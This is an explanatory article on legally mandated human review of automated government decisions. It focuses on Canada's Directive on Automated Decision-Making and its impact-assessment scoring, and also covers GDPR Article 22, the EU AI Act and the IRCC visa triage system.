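# Mandated human review in automated government decisions: Canada, GDPR Article 22 and the EU AI Act

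## What does it mean to require a human in an automated government decision?

Mandated human review is a legal duty to have a person examine a case that a public body decides wholly or partly by computer. The person may act before or after the decision takes effect, and must have some power over the result. Governments use software to help decide benefit claims, visa and permit applications, and traffic fines. Three sets of rules impose this kind of duty for some of these decisions: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the human-oversight duties of the EU's AI Act. They differ in which decisions they cover and what they require of the person. All three assume that someone in the agency can notice a wrong decision, stop it and leave a record, and much of the debate about them is over whether this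 is true.

### Decisions, systems and degrees of automation

An administrative decision is a decision that a public body makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. This definition follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whose 2023 text also requires that an authorized official make the decision under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative. Refusing someone a housing benefit is an administrative decision, but writing a research paper about housing benefits is not.

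The same text defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". How sophisticated the technology is doesn't matter. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a list of hand-written rules can qualify just as a machine-learning model can, if it does work that would otherwise require an official's judgement. A program that adds up a fee from a published price list does not qualify.

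Suppose the woman applies for her housing benefit online. Software does the clerical work of checking that she has left no field blank. A second program compares the income she declared with tax records and finds a mismatch, because the records still show a job she lost in the spring. The mismatch raises her fraud score, which moves her claim out of the fast queue. Another program then applies the eligibility rules to the higher income figure and proposes a refusal. An official opens the file, reads the proposal and confirms it, and a letter goes out.

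This is partial automation. The Canadian guide uses the term for any system that gives an officer information, makes an assessment that influences the officer, or takes one decision in a series that leads to the final one. The housing claim has examples of each. The automation becomes full if the agency removes the official and lets the program send the letter. The two letters could be identical, in which case the claimant could not tell from the letter whether an official was involved.

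The mistake in her case occurred at the income check, before the official saw anything. Someone who reads only the proposal sees a claimant over the income limit and a rule correctly applied. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the general point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation already contains smaller decisions made by the system. Where staff rely heavily on such recommendations, the EDPS says the agency should treat the system as though it were deciding alone. This matters legally in Europe because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the official's click may be enough to take a case outside it.

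### Three places for a person

An agency can put a person before the decision, in the position of its maker, or after it for those who ask.

An official involved before the decision would call the claimant about the income mismatch, learn about the lost job and correct the figure. The program would then apply the rules. An official who made the decision would read the whole file and treat the system's proposal as one piece of evidence. If officials were involved only after the decision, nobody would look at the case until the claimant objected, and an official would then review the refusal from scratch.

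The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, since the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Review on request is much cheaper because most people never ask for it. It also puts the work on claimants, who have to find the procedure and get by without the money while the agency reviews the decision. They first have to suspect a mistake, which is hard if they never learn, for example, that a tax record was out of date.

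### Why governments once had people by default

For most of the twentieth century, no law needed to require a person in these decisions because there was no other way to make them. The classic account of the people who made these decisions is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Lipsky (1980). His "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions together are the agency's policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

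Every attempt to remove discretion from these jobs failed. Lipsky argues that many of the situations are too complicated to handle by a fixed procedure, and that others call for a response to the individual person. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States had become so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently. Supervisors wanted results, while staff wanted to get through their caseloads and keep their freedom of judgement, and staff had many quiet ways of doing so.

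Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how officials at two large Dutch agencies lost discretion over individual cases. At the agency that paid student grants, officials at first knew many of their applicants, telephoned to ask how their studies were going, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officer who formally assessed an application only pressed a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

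Bovens and Zouridis call the older arrangement, in which staff handle each case fully, a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff handle cases partly, working through a screen, and in a system-level bureaucracy they no longer handle individual cases. Their other example, speeding fines, changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and a judge might later weigh the circumstances. After that, cameras recorded the number plate and a central office sent out the fine with no human step. A driver could appeal to the public prosecutor, the first person to look at the case, but few did. The prosecutor could also do less than before, since the new law no longer allowed a reduced fine for a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing.

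In these agencies, judgement moved to the designers, who had to choose definitions and settle vague terms when they turned a statute into code. In the student grant system, they built in a particular reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the system gets every affected file wrong at once, rather than only the files one official would have handled.

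Bovens and Zouridis confined their account to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Later evidence also complicates the idea that software changes officials' behaviour by reducing their discretion. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, used survey and factual data on 549 Dutch inspectors. They found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had and changed how they enforced the rules, but that the loss of felt discretion did not explain the change in enforcement.

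The remedies Bovens and Zouridis proposed include hardship clauses and a citizen's charter in which the agency guarantees that a staff member will assess a person's individual situation on request. This guarantee is close to a modern review duty. The law would bring back, for some cases, the official who used to handle every case.

### Two reasons to keep the person

One reason to require a human is to correct mistakes in individual cases. The woman who lost her job needs someone who can consider a fact the form has no box for. Bovens and Zouridis call the danger of ignoring such facts "digital rigidity". A rule that ignores every special circumstance can be arbitrary, just as an official acting on a whim can. The EDPS gives a welfare example much like the housing claim, in which a well-designed system would alert an operator when income records conflict. It warns that many systems have no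 way to do this.

The other reason for requiring a human is that an official who handles cases can question a government instruction, delay it or refuse to carry it out. Lipsky gives an example from New York, where a law sponsored by Governor Nelson Rockefeller set severe mandatory sentences for drug dealers. The law also applied to addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose, and their minimum sentence was life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging them with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought proportionate. A minister who needs thousands of officials to carry out a harsh policy risks similar resistance, whereas in a system-level agency the minister needs only a change to the code and the cooperation of those who maintain it.

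A reviewer can serve one of these purposes without serving another. An appeals officer with authority over one file at a time may help many claimants without changing the policy that led to their refusals. A senior official who must approve a system before launch could block that policy without reviewing any individual case. It is harder to know whether a legally required reviewer would resist a government, as Kuh resisted the legislature, than whether one can correct an income figure.

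### The case against

Human review costs money and takes time. Agencies usually automate to make decisions faster, but an official needs enough time to read a case to judge it properly. Each minute of serious review therefore reduces the time saved, and other claimants wait longer.

Discretion also makes decisions less consistent. Under the old Dutch grant system, one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Lipsky describes a worse case in Boston, where the city's housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 to integrate its projects by race. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. The rule was fair, but staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants got around it with the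 same discretion that had let Kuh soften a harsh law. They told those tenants how to qualify as emergencies, and handled other applications routinely or mislaid them.

A more technical objection is that a person and a machine together may do worse than either alone. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 in comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too much. This over-reliance is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis suggested that the screen-level office, where officials use a computer to decide cases, might be the worst of their three arrangements. The EDPS adds that agencies may test a system less carefully if they expect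 a reviewer to catch its faults.

These objections are strongest where the rule is simple and the data are good. An official who confirms that an applicant is over 18 adds little. The objections are much weaker where the outcome depends on a disputed fact or a vague term, because somebody has to exercise judgement. Without a reviewer, that person will be a system designer who never meets the claimant. The objections also apply more to badly equipped reviewers than to review itself, so the terms of the duty are important.

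### Five tests of a review duty

The EDPS, drawing on Sterz et al. (2024), lists four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let the operator intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, be truly free to disagree, and intend to do the job properly. A statute can do little about intentions, but it can specify which cases need a person and when, and require the agency to keep evidence of what the person did. Combining these legal choices with the practical conditions gives five tests, illustrated here with the housing claim.

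| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions trigger the duty? | An official examines every proposed refusal. | The agency avoids review by labelling the system "advisory". |
| When does the person act? | The official checks the income figure before the refusal takes effect. | The claimant loses her flat before anyone opens the file. |
| What may the person change? | The official can grant the benefit against the system's proposal. | The official can correct her address but has to leave the refusal in place. |
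| Does the person have the means to judge? | The official sees the tax record, understands the score and has time to telephone. | The official sees a red flag and has a minute for each case. |
| What record remains? | The file holds the proposal, the official's decision and the reasons for it. | The file says "refused", and nobody can tell who or what decided. |

The third test is about overrides, where a reviewer departs from the system's decision or recommendation. A formal power to override is worth little unless the fourth test is also met. A review process can pass four tests and still not help a claimant whose case fails the first, because even a well-equipped reviewer can't help with cases they never receive.

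### The three regimes

Canada's directive is the oldest of the three as a rule written specifically for automated government decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government launched it in March 2019, required new systems to comply from April 2020 and last amended it in June 2025. The directive is executive policy issued by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets binding administrative rules for federal departments, so the government can change it without Parliament. It binds about 97 federal institutions and sets safeguards for each system according to its impact level.

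The GDPR is legislation that the EU adopted in 2016. As an EU regulation, it has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. It binds both companies and public bodies when they process personal data, and Article 22 covers automated decisions about individuals.

The AI Act, also an EU regulation, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It binds providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. A welfare office that buys a scoring tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own can be both.

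## How does Canada decide which decisions need a human?

Canada's directive sets human-review rules for each system as a whole. A department automating a decision answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and the score places its system at one of four impact levels. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision in every case. At Levels I and II, the system may decide alone, even if a case turns out to be unusual or the decision seriously harms someone. A claimant with a difficult case can't use the directive to demand a human decision. Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department only has to offer her any existing means of challenging the decision.

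### From project to launch

Suppose a federal department ran the housing benefit and wanted software to check incomes, score claims for fraud and propose refusals. The directive would apply even if an official signed every refusal, because it covers partial automation. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, it also covers a pilot once the pilot's output contributes to decisions about real clients.

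The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is normally responsible for following the rules. The department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, before it buys or builds anything. It completes the AIA at the start of the design phase, and the result shows which safeguards it will need. At Level II and above, it also commissions experts to peer review the system and the AIA.

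Shortly before launch, the department completes the AIA again to check that its answers describe the system as built. It then publishes the result in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes this procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

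After launch, the department must review the AIA on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at the two highest levels. Under the scope guide, a new group of clients or a new service counts as a significant change. Security patches don't count, and neither does retraining that doesn't significantly affect how a model works. The department has to judge whether the effect is significant, and retraining can change which claims a fraud model flags.

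### How the questionnaire produces a level

The AIA has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by the impact of the decision (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The department's score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

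Every scored answer has a fixed weight. For example, the Government of Canada's notes to the tool's published code describe a question on which "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. Two of the officials who oversee the AIA, interviewed in *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), set the points for a question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The weights are therefore policy judgements, and a score of 54% is not an estimate of how likely a system is to harm someone.

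The weights can produce odd results. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), a federal department that handles public servants' pay, assessed an AI assistant meant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay cases. In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, using personal information added four points and combining several data sources added another four. A "moderate" effect on people's health and well-being added two points, while "little to no" effect would have added one. Adding a second database could therefore raise a system's score more than a somewhat larger effect on the department's clients would.

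This makes some sense, because a system that draws on more data sources has more opportunities for errors like the mismatch between two sources that began the housing claimant's problem. But the score determines whether she gets a human decision, and the case for one depends largely on how a refusal would affect her.

### How good precautions can remove the human

The AIA also has 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. Ten of these points are for consultations, and the other 67 are for measures such as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail, giving reasons, offering a way to appeal and protecting privacy. A department gets a 15% deduction from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

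Suppose the housing system has 92 risk points. This is 54% of 169, so the system is at Level III and an official must make the final decision. The department has 61 mitigation points, or 79%, which is just too few for the deduction. It then earns one more point:

- Mitigation: 62 ÷ 77 = 80.5%, so the deduction applies.
- Adjusted score: 92 × 0.85 = 78.2 points.
- Percentage: 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46%, which is Level II.

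The software can now send out refusals without an official. It handles the same claims and has the same effects on claimants as before.

The notes to the code explain the weights but not the 15% deduction. PSPC's result shows that the deduction is 15% of the department's own score, not fifteen percentage points. The pay assistant had 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points, and its final score was 46, which is 85% of 54 after rounding. The 37 mitigation points were just enough to qualify for the deduction under an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The pay assistant was at Level II with or without the deduction.

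On the current scale, the deduction moves any system with 87 to 99 risk points from Level III to Level II, and any system with 129 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III. A system above 149 points stays at Level IV whatever precautions the department takes.

Carrying out the safeguards required at a given level doesn't lower a project's level, which can change only through a new AIA. But every department completes the AIA twice, during design and again before launch, so a project first rated Level III could drop to Level II if the department had more mitigation measures to report the second time.

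The deduction rewards departments for careful work, and some of that work may prevent more wrong refusals than an official would catch. Clean data would have prevented the housing claimant's refusal. But most of the measures that earn points can't do what a reviewer does in a single case. An audit trail helps an investigator reconstruct the refusal later, but a reviewer could phone the claimant to ask about the lost job. The deduction is easier to defend when it moves a system from Level IV to Level III, because an official still makes the final decision. When it moves a system from Level III to Level II, a department can avoid human review partly by earning points for consultation and privacy.

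### Departments score themselves

The department that wants the system also answers the assessment's questions. According to Kaye, departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's AIA team. Benoit Deshaies, who directs that team's work on responsible data and AI, told her that assessments tend to be stronger when departments work with the team, and acknowledged that their quality varies. IT departments had often run the early assessments, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do them. The Secretariat now recommends a team with several kinds of expertise and tells departments to have documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it.

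If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a department that doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong decision would last gets a lower risk score than one that reports it would last for years. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer and would give departments a reason to investigate.

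PSPC's answers show how much room for judgement there is. The department said that the clients were particularly vulnerable and that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny. It also said that decisions would have little to no impact on anyone's economic interests, although the assistant was for pay cases more than a year old. It explained this answer by referring to the prototype, which used synthetic data. The answer may be fair for a prototype, but it would be hard to defend for a system handling real people's pay. The second AIA is supposed to catch this kind of difference.

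Departments can also try out different answers. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* states on its start page that users' answers stay on their computers and that they can run the tool as often as they need. A team could compare two designs and choose the less risky one. It could also look for answers that avoid Level III, and the Secretariat would see only the version the team published. Kaye doesn't report any department doing this.

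The main outside check is peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers begin by comparing the AIA's answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. They can also ask for the source code, the test results and information about the data's source.

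But the department selects the reviewers and may pay them. It can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason, and the guide only encourages it to publish its response. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report before launch, so the person who receives the criticism may also want the system running.

Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department underestimates a system's risks enough to place it there, no outside expert has to check the department's answers. A small underestimate can be enough, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show for a model that helps staff prioritize benefit claims for recalculation. The model had 30 risk points, or 24% of the earlier maximum, and its 29 mitigation points earned no deduction. Three more risk points would have put it at Level II, which requires peer review and public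 notice. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's assessment, a "yes" to the question about vulnerable clients was worth three points.

### What each level requires

The table gives the main rules in the 2023 text. The June 2025 amendments may have changed some entries, but the numbers of peer reviewers match current guidance.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
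| Expected effects | Little or none; brief and reversible | Moderate; short-term and likely reversible | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high; permanent |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | People intervene at specified points, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice that a system is involved | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
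| Explanation | A general explanation on a public website | An individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation about the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
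| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the rule on human involvement does well on two of the five tests, because the official acts before the decision takes effect and has power over the result. The rule is much weaker on whether the official has the means to judge. It requires "specific human intervention points" but lets the department choose them and doesn't specify what the official must look at. In the housing claimant's case, the department could put the intervention after the software had proposed a refusal, when the official might no longer see the income error. Training would help the official understand how the software works, but the requirements by level set no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases an official handles in a day.

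The explanation rule may help her more. It begins at Level II, so it covers refusals that no official has seen. The department must tell her what data it used, where the data came from, how it evaluated them, and which factors led to the refusal. From this she could work out, though only after the refusal, that the tax record still showed her old job. At Level I she would get only a general description on a website, from which she couldn't learn that her own record is out of date.

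The approval rules give someone the power to stop a whole system before it handles any cases. The deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department, has this power at Level III, and the Treasury Board, whose members are ministers, has it at Level IV. The outside experts can criticize a system but can't veto it, because approval stays inside the government at every level.

### How the rules have changed

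The government has reviewed the directive four times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's slides for the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) summarize the earlier reviews. The 2021 amendments strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance and clarified the wording. The version the Government of Canada published that year already required a meaningful explanation to the people affected. A second review, in 2021–22, produced guidance on how to interpret the directive.

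The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) lists seven changes made in April 2023, none of which concerned who makes the final decision. The amendments extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening. Departments had to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launching a system, and the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation became stricter. Departments also had to consider how a project would affect different groups of people, and the AIA gained questions about disability and the reasons for automating. Existing systems had until April 2024 to comply with the new measures.

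The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. The timetable in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* allowed comments until 8 January 2025 and scheduled publication for late spring. The government amended the directive in June 2025.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets the detailed proposals beside the 2023 text. Several would have tightened the rules on human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. This comes closer to requiring a real review than the 2023 wording. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override its decisions.

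Other proposals would have extended notice and training to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II. The assistant deputy minister would also have to approve the AIA and, before launch, a summary of how the system complied with the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of departments' reports. Departments would no longer have to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that this requirement applies to no other federal software.

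Later guidance confirms some of these changes. The Secretariat's AIA page of May 2026 describes a duty, absent from the 2023 text, to approve the assessment when updating it. It also cites a second reporting requirement, subsection 6.5.2, the number the proposals gave to the compliance summary. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, according to the same page. The guidance is less clear about the exact wording adopted for each level.

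The questionnaire has also become longer. The earlier edition had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and a department needed 37 mitigation points for the deduction. It now needs 62. Scores from older and newer assessments can therefore be compared only as percentages.

### Recording overrides

The 2023 text doesn't specifically require departments to record overrides. They must document the decisions of their automated systems, which leaves a gap when a system only recommends. If the software recommends refusing the housing claim and the official grants it, the final decision is the official's. A file containing only that decision wouldn't show that the software had got it wrong.

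The 2024 proposals would have closed this gap in two ways. Departments would have to document a system's assessments as well as its decisions. A new subsection, 6.3.3, would also require them to document complaints, unexpected impacts and "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system". They would then have to use these records to find and correct problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented this as a duty to document system failures and listed it among the protections for people with disabilities.

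The government probably adopted some form of the duty to record overrides, but the guidance doesn't confirm it. Peer review was in subsection 6.3.5 of the 2023 text and would have moved to 6.3.6 under the proposals. The current peer-review guide puts it at 6.3.7, while the AIA page still puts outcome monitoring at 6.3.2, so the government must have added two subsections between them. One could contain this duty, but the numbering doesn't show what either new subsection requires.

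An official who corrects one income figure helps one claimant, but if such a record showed two hundred similar corrections, the department could see that its tax data lag behind job losses and fix the income check for everyone. A record with almost no overrides is harder to interpret, because the system may be very accurate or officials may be approving whatever it proposes. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cases in which the official agreed with the system.

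The log would also be more useful if officials had to give a reason for each override and departments had to publish how often overrides happen. The proposed wording requires neither. Without a reason, a department might be unable to distinguish a corrected mistake from a favour to a particular applicant. Departments would have to publish information about how effective and efficient a system is, but they could do this without revealing how often their officials disagreed with it.

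## Has Canada's directive been followed in practice?

Federal departments have followed the directive at least in part, but the published records don't show how many systems needed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and never got one. Departments completed very few AIAs in the first years and have published more since. The best-documented system sorts visa applications at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC has published an AIA and a peer review for it, and says an officer makes every refusal. Applicants still can't find out how the system sorted their applications, and the Federal Court has given them little help.

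### A slow start

In *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*, Reevely (2021) reported that departments had put only two tools through the assessment by late October 2021, eighteen months after the duty began. Treasury Board officials had drafted a review of the directive that spring. The law professor Teresa Scassa told Reevely that the officials had reviewed the directive's text but not how it worked in practice, and she asked whether anyone was using it.

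The total had reached five by the third review, in 2022–23. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies suggested several reasons for the low number. The directive exempted systems that departments had built or bought before April 2020, and the pandemic had drawn staff away to other work. Many institutions might not have known about the directive. The exemption could explain the low number without any breach of the rules, but a department that didn't know about the directive could easily have launched a system without an assessment.

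Publication then sped up. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, put the total at 22 in August 2024, with nearly half of the assessments covering IRCC systems. At least five more followed. Four appeared on the Open Government Portal: one from the Canada Border Services Agency in November 2024, for its Remote Reporting program; two from Employment and Social Development Canada in 2025, for student-loan repayment assistance and the Temporary Foreign Worker Program; and one from IRCC in August 2025, for facial recognition in the passport program. The fifth, the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), was released in March 2026 and covers a virtual assistant for handling public servants' pay. The total is therefore at least 27, unless a department has withdrawn one.

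### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the government published its first public register of AI systems, covering over 400 systems in 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in the full dataset. About 160 (39%) were in production, and 44% were still in development.

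Much of the gap between 27 assessments and 160 working systems may be legitimate. The register includes many tools that may play no part in administrative decisions, such as chatbots, legal research tools and software that summarizes documents. Some systems also predate the directive, as the government has used AI since at least 1994.

Departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, but some of these may still fall under the directive, because a tool that only officials see can affect what they decide. For example, one registered system highlights details for officers reviewing employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Whether a system uses personal information may better indicate whether it needs an assessment. About 21% of the systems do, or roughly 88, which is still three times the number of known assessments. Some of those 88 won't need an assessment because they don't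 help decide anyone's case, for example if they monitor computer networks.

The register can't show whether departments have followed the directive. The Government of Canada describes it as an early version that staff assembled from existing sources, including the AIAs, so a system that no department assessed could be missing from the register too. The register also covers only AI, while the directive covers simpler rule-based software as well. The fields that Das and colleagues list for each entry include the system's status, vendor and data sources, but not its impact level. They found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or how free they are to depart from it. Readers therefore usually can't tell from the register whether the official using a system can notice and correct its mistakes.

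### Impact levels and compliance checks

The published totals don't break the assessments down by impact level, so someone would have to go through the individual results to find out how many systems have ever reached Level III or IV. The visa triage system and the pay assistant are at Level II, and the benefit recalculation model is at Level I, so none of the three needs a person to make the final decision. Three systems are too few to show how systems are distributed across the levels, but they include the one that has attracted the most attention from lawyers and researchers.

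Official statements about compliance are positive. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer for Parliament, reported that neither the department nor any of its employees had been found in breach of the directive. It also reported that the department had received a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the Management Accountability Framework, which the government uses to assess how departments are run. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat was using that framework to check compliance with the directive's transparency rules. A department can do well on transparency by publishing the required documents, even if its officials don't review cases carefully.

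The absence of a finding against IRCC is also weak evidence of compliance if few people were checking. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted in its third review complained that the public had little information about whether departments met the requirements. Bitar and colleagues noted that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. In its fourth review, the Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. At an event of the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, participants heard that the Treasury Board was making the AIA more flexible for low-impact systems to encourage compliance. Both steps suggest that officials were not confident that departments were already following the rules.

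### Visa triage at the immigration department

A temporary resident visa lets someone from abroad visit Canada. According to the Open Government Portal, IRCC released the AIA for its visa triage system in January 2022 and modified the record in January 2025. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examined the assessment and the peer review by the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency.

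The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity. It also decides that the applicant is eligible in some of the simpler cases. An officer then checks admissibility, which is a separate question covering matters such as security, and can reopen the eligibility decision if something looks wrong. Officers decide eligibility in the remaining cases. IRCC states in the AIA that the system never refuses an application and that an officer makes every final decision.

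IRCC has therefore kept more human involvement than Level II requires. IRCC itself chose to include the safeguard that matters most to a visitor, and the directive wouldn't stop the department from removing it if an updated AIA still put the system at Level II.

The model is a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple questions about the application. The NRC's reviewers praised it as transparent but suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the models every three months, so the questions may change each time.

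According to the AIA, officers don't know the rules for triage or automatic approval and receive no information about the system's analysis. An advantage of IRCC's approach is that officers can't defer to a risk score they never see. But it also makes it harder for them to tell when the system has misread an application and put it in the wrong tier. An officer may notice that an applicant shouldn't have been found eligible, because those files arrive with eligibility already approved. It is harder to notice when the system fails to recognize a simple application and leaves it for full assessment, because the officer sees an ordinary file. The applicant then waits longer than necessary.

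IRCC rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only favourable findings. That rating is reasonable if the only harm is a wrongful refusal. It is less convincing if delay is also a harm, because faster approval for some applicants does nothing for those with complicated files, who may need help most. The practice is no longer limited to visitors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists temporary work permits and passports among the routine, low-risk cases that IRCC now uses AI to streamline.

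### What applicants could work out

To study the system from applicants' perspective, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, dated June 2021 to September 2025, from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by theme into 42 clusters, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with temporary resident visas. Those three clusters contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

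One person wrote about a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada, but the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the trip. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Other users answered such questions with tips from their own cases, such as proving that they owned property or attaching a letter from an employer. One user reported that the official waiting-time estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once was trying to work out how to get them to Canada before her due date in November.

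The researchers describe three gaps between IRCC's account and the applicants' experience. The department's experts can interpret the model, but applicants have to guess its criteria. IRCC presents the process as uniform, while applicants suspect that their nationality or the office handling their file makes a difference. IRCC rates the effects as moderate and reversible in the AIA, but a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth is of little use. The AIA questionnaire also limits what outsiders can learn, since only nine of its 65 risk questions call for a long written explanation.

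Das and colleagues don't claim that the posts represent applicants in general, and people whose visas arrived quickly have less reason to post. More importantly, the people posting couldn't know whether the triage system had affected them. By IRCC's account, an officer refused the man with the layover, and an officer without software might have refused him too. The study is good evidence that applicants don't understand how IRCC handles their applications, but it can't show that triage caused any particular delay or refusal.

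Another tool provides some evidence for the suspicion about nationality. Kaye describes a triage system for an international youth work program, for which IRCC published an analysis of how the tool affects different groups, an unusual step. Immigration lawyers learned from the analysis that country of origin, travel history and medical requests all affect how the tool categorizes applicants. Using this information may be lawful and relevant to the decision, but without the analysis the lawyers would have had no way to argue about its use.

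### Can an applicant challenge the triage?

Immigration lawyers say that applicants can't contest how automated triage classifies their files. *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan's article for New Canadian Media, quotes the lawyer Yameena Ansari, who said there was "no formal mechanism" for doing so. Applicants rarely learn how their file moved through the system, and the records they can request don't plainly state whether automated triage played a part. They can challenge a refusal, but without seeing the classification that preceded it.

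Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, doubted that officers give files much attention, citing internal IRCC figures which suggest that they spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also argued that officers who receive a high-risk file tend to look for reasons to refuse it, which would be a form of automation bias. This seems to conflict with the AIA, according to which officers receive no information about the system's analysis. She had seen language about risk indicators in officers' notes, but only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Such notes may come from other tools, and officers may not record everything they see. The two-minute figure is more worrying, because an officer with so little time would struggle to check a bank statement against the stated purpose of a trip, whether or not the triage causes bias.

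IRCC replied that it trains officers to assess everyone fairly "regardless of country of origin". It described its automated tools as "primarily rules-based" and said they work under human oversight and don't make or alter decisions. Refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The department also cited its AIAs and the AI register as evidence of transparency.

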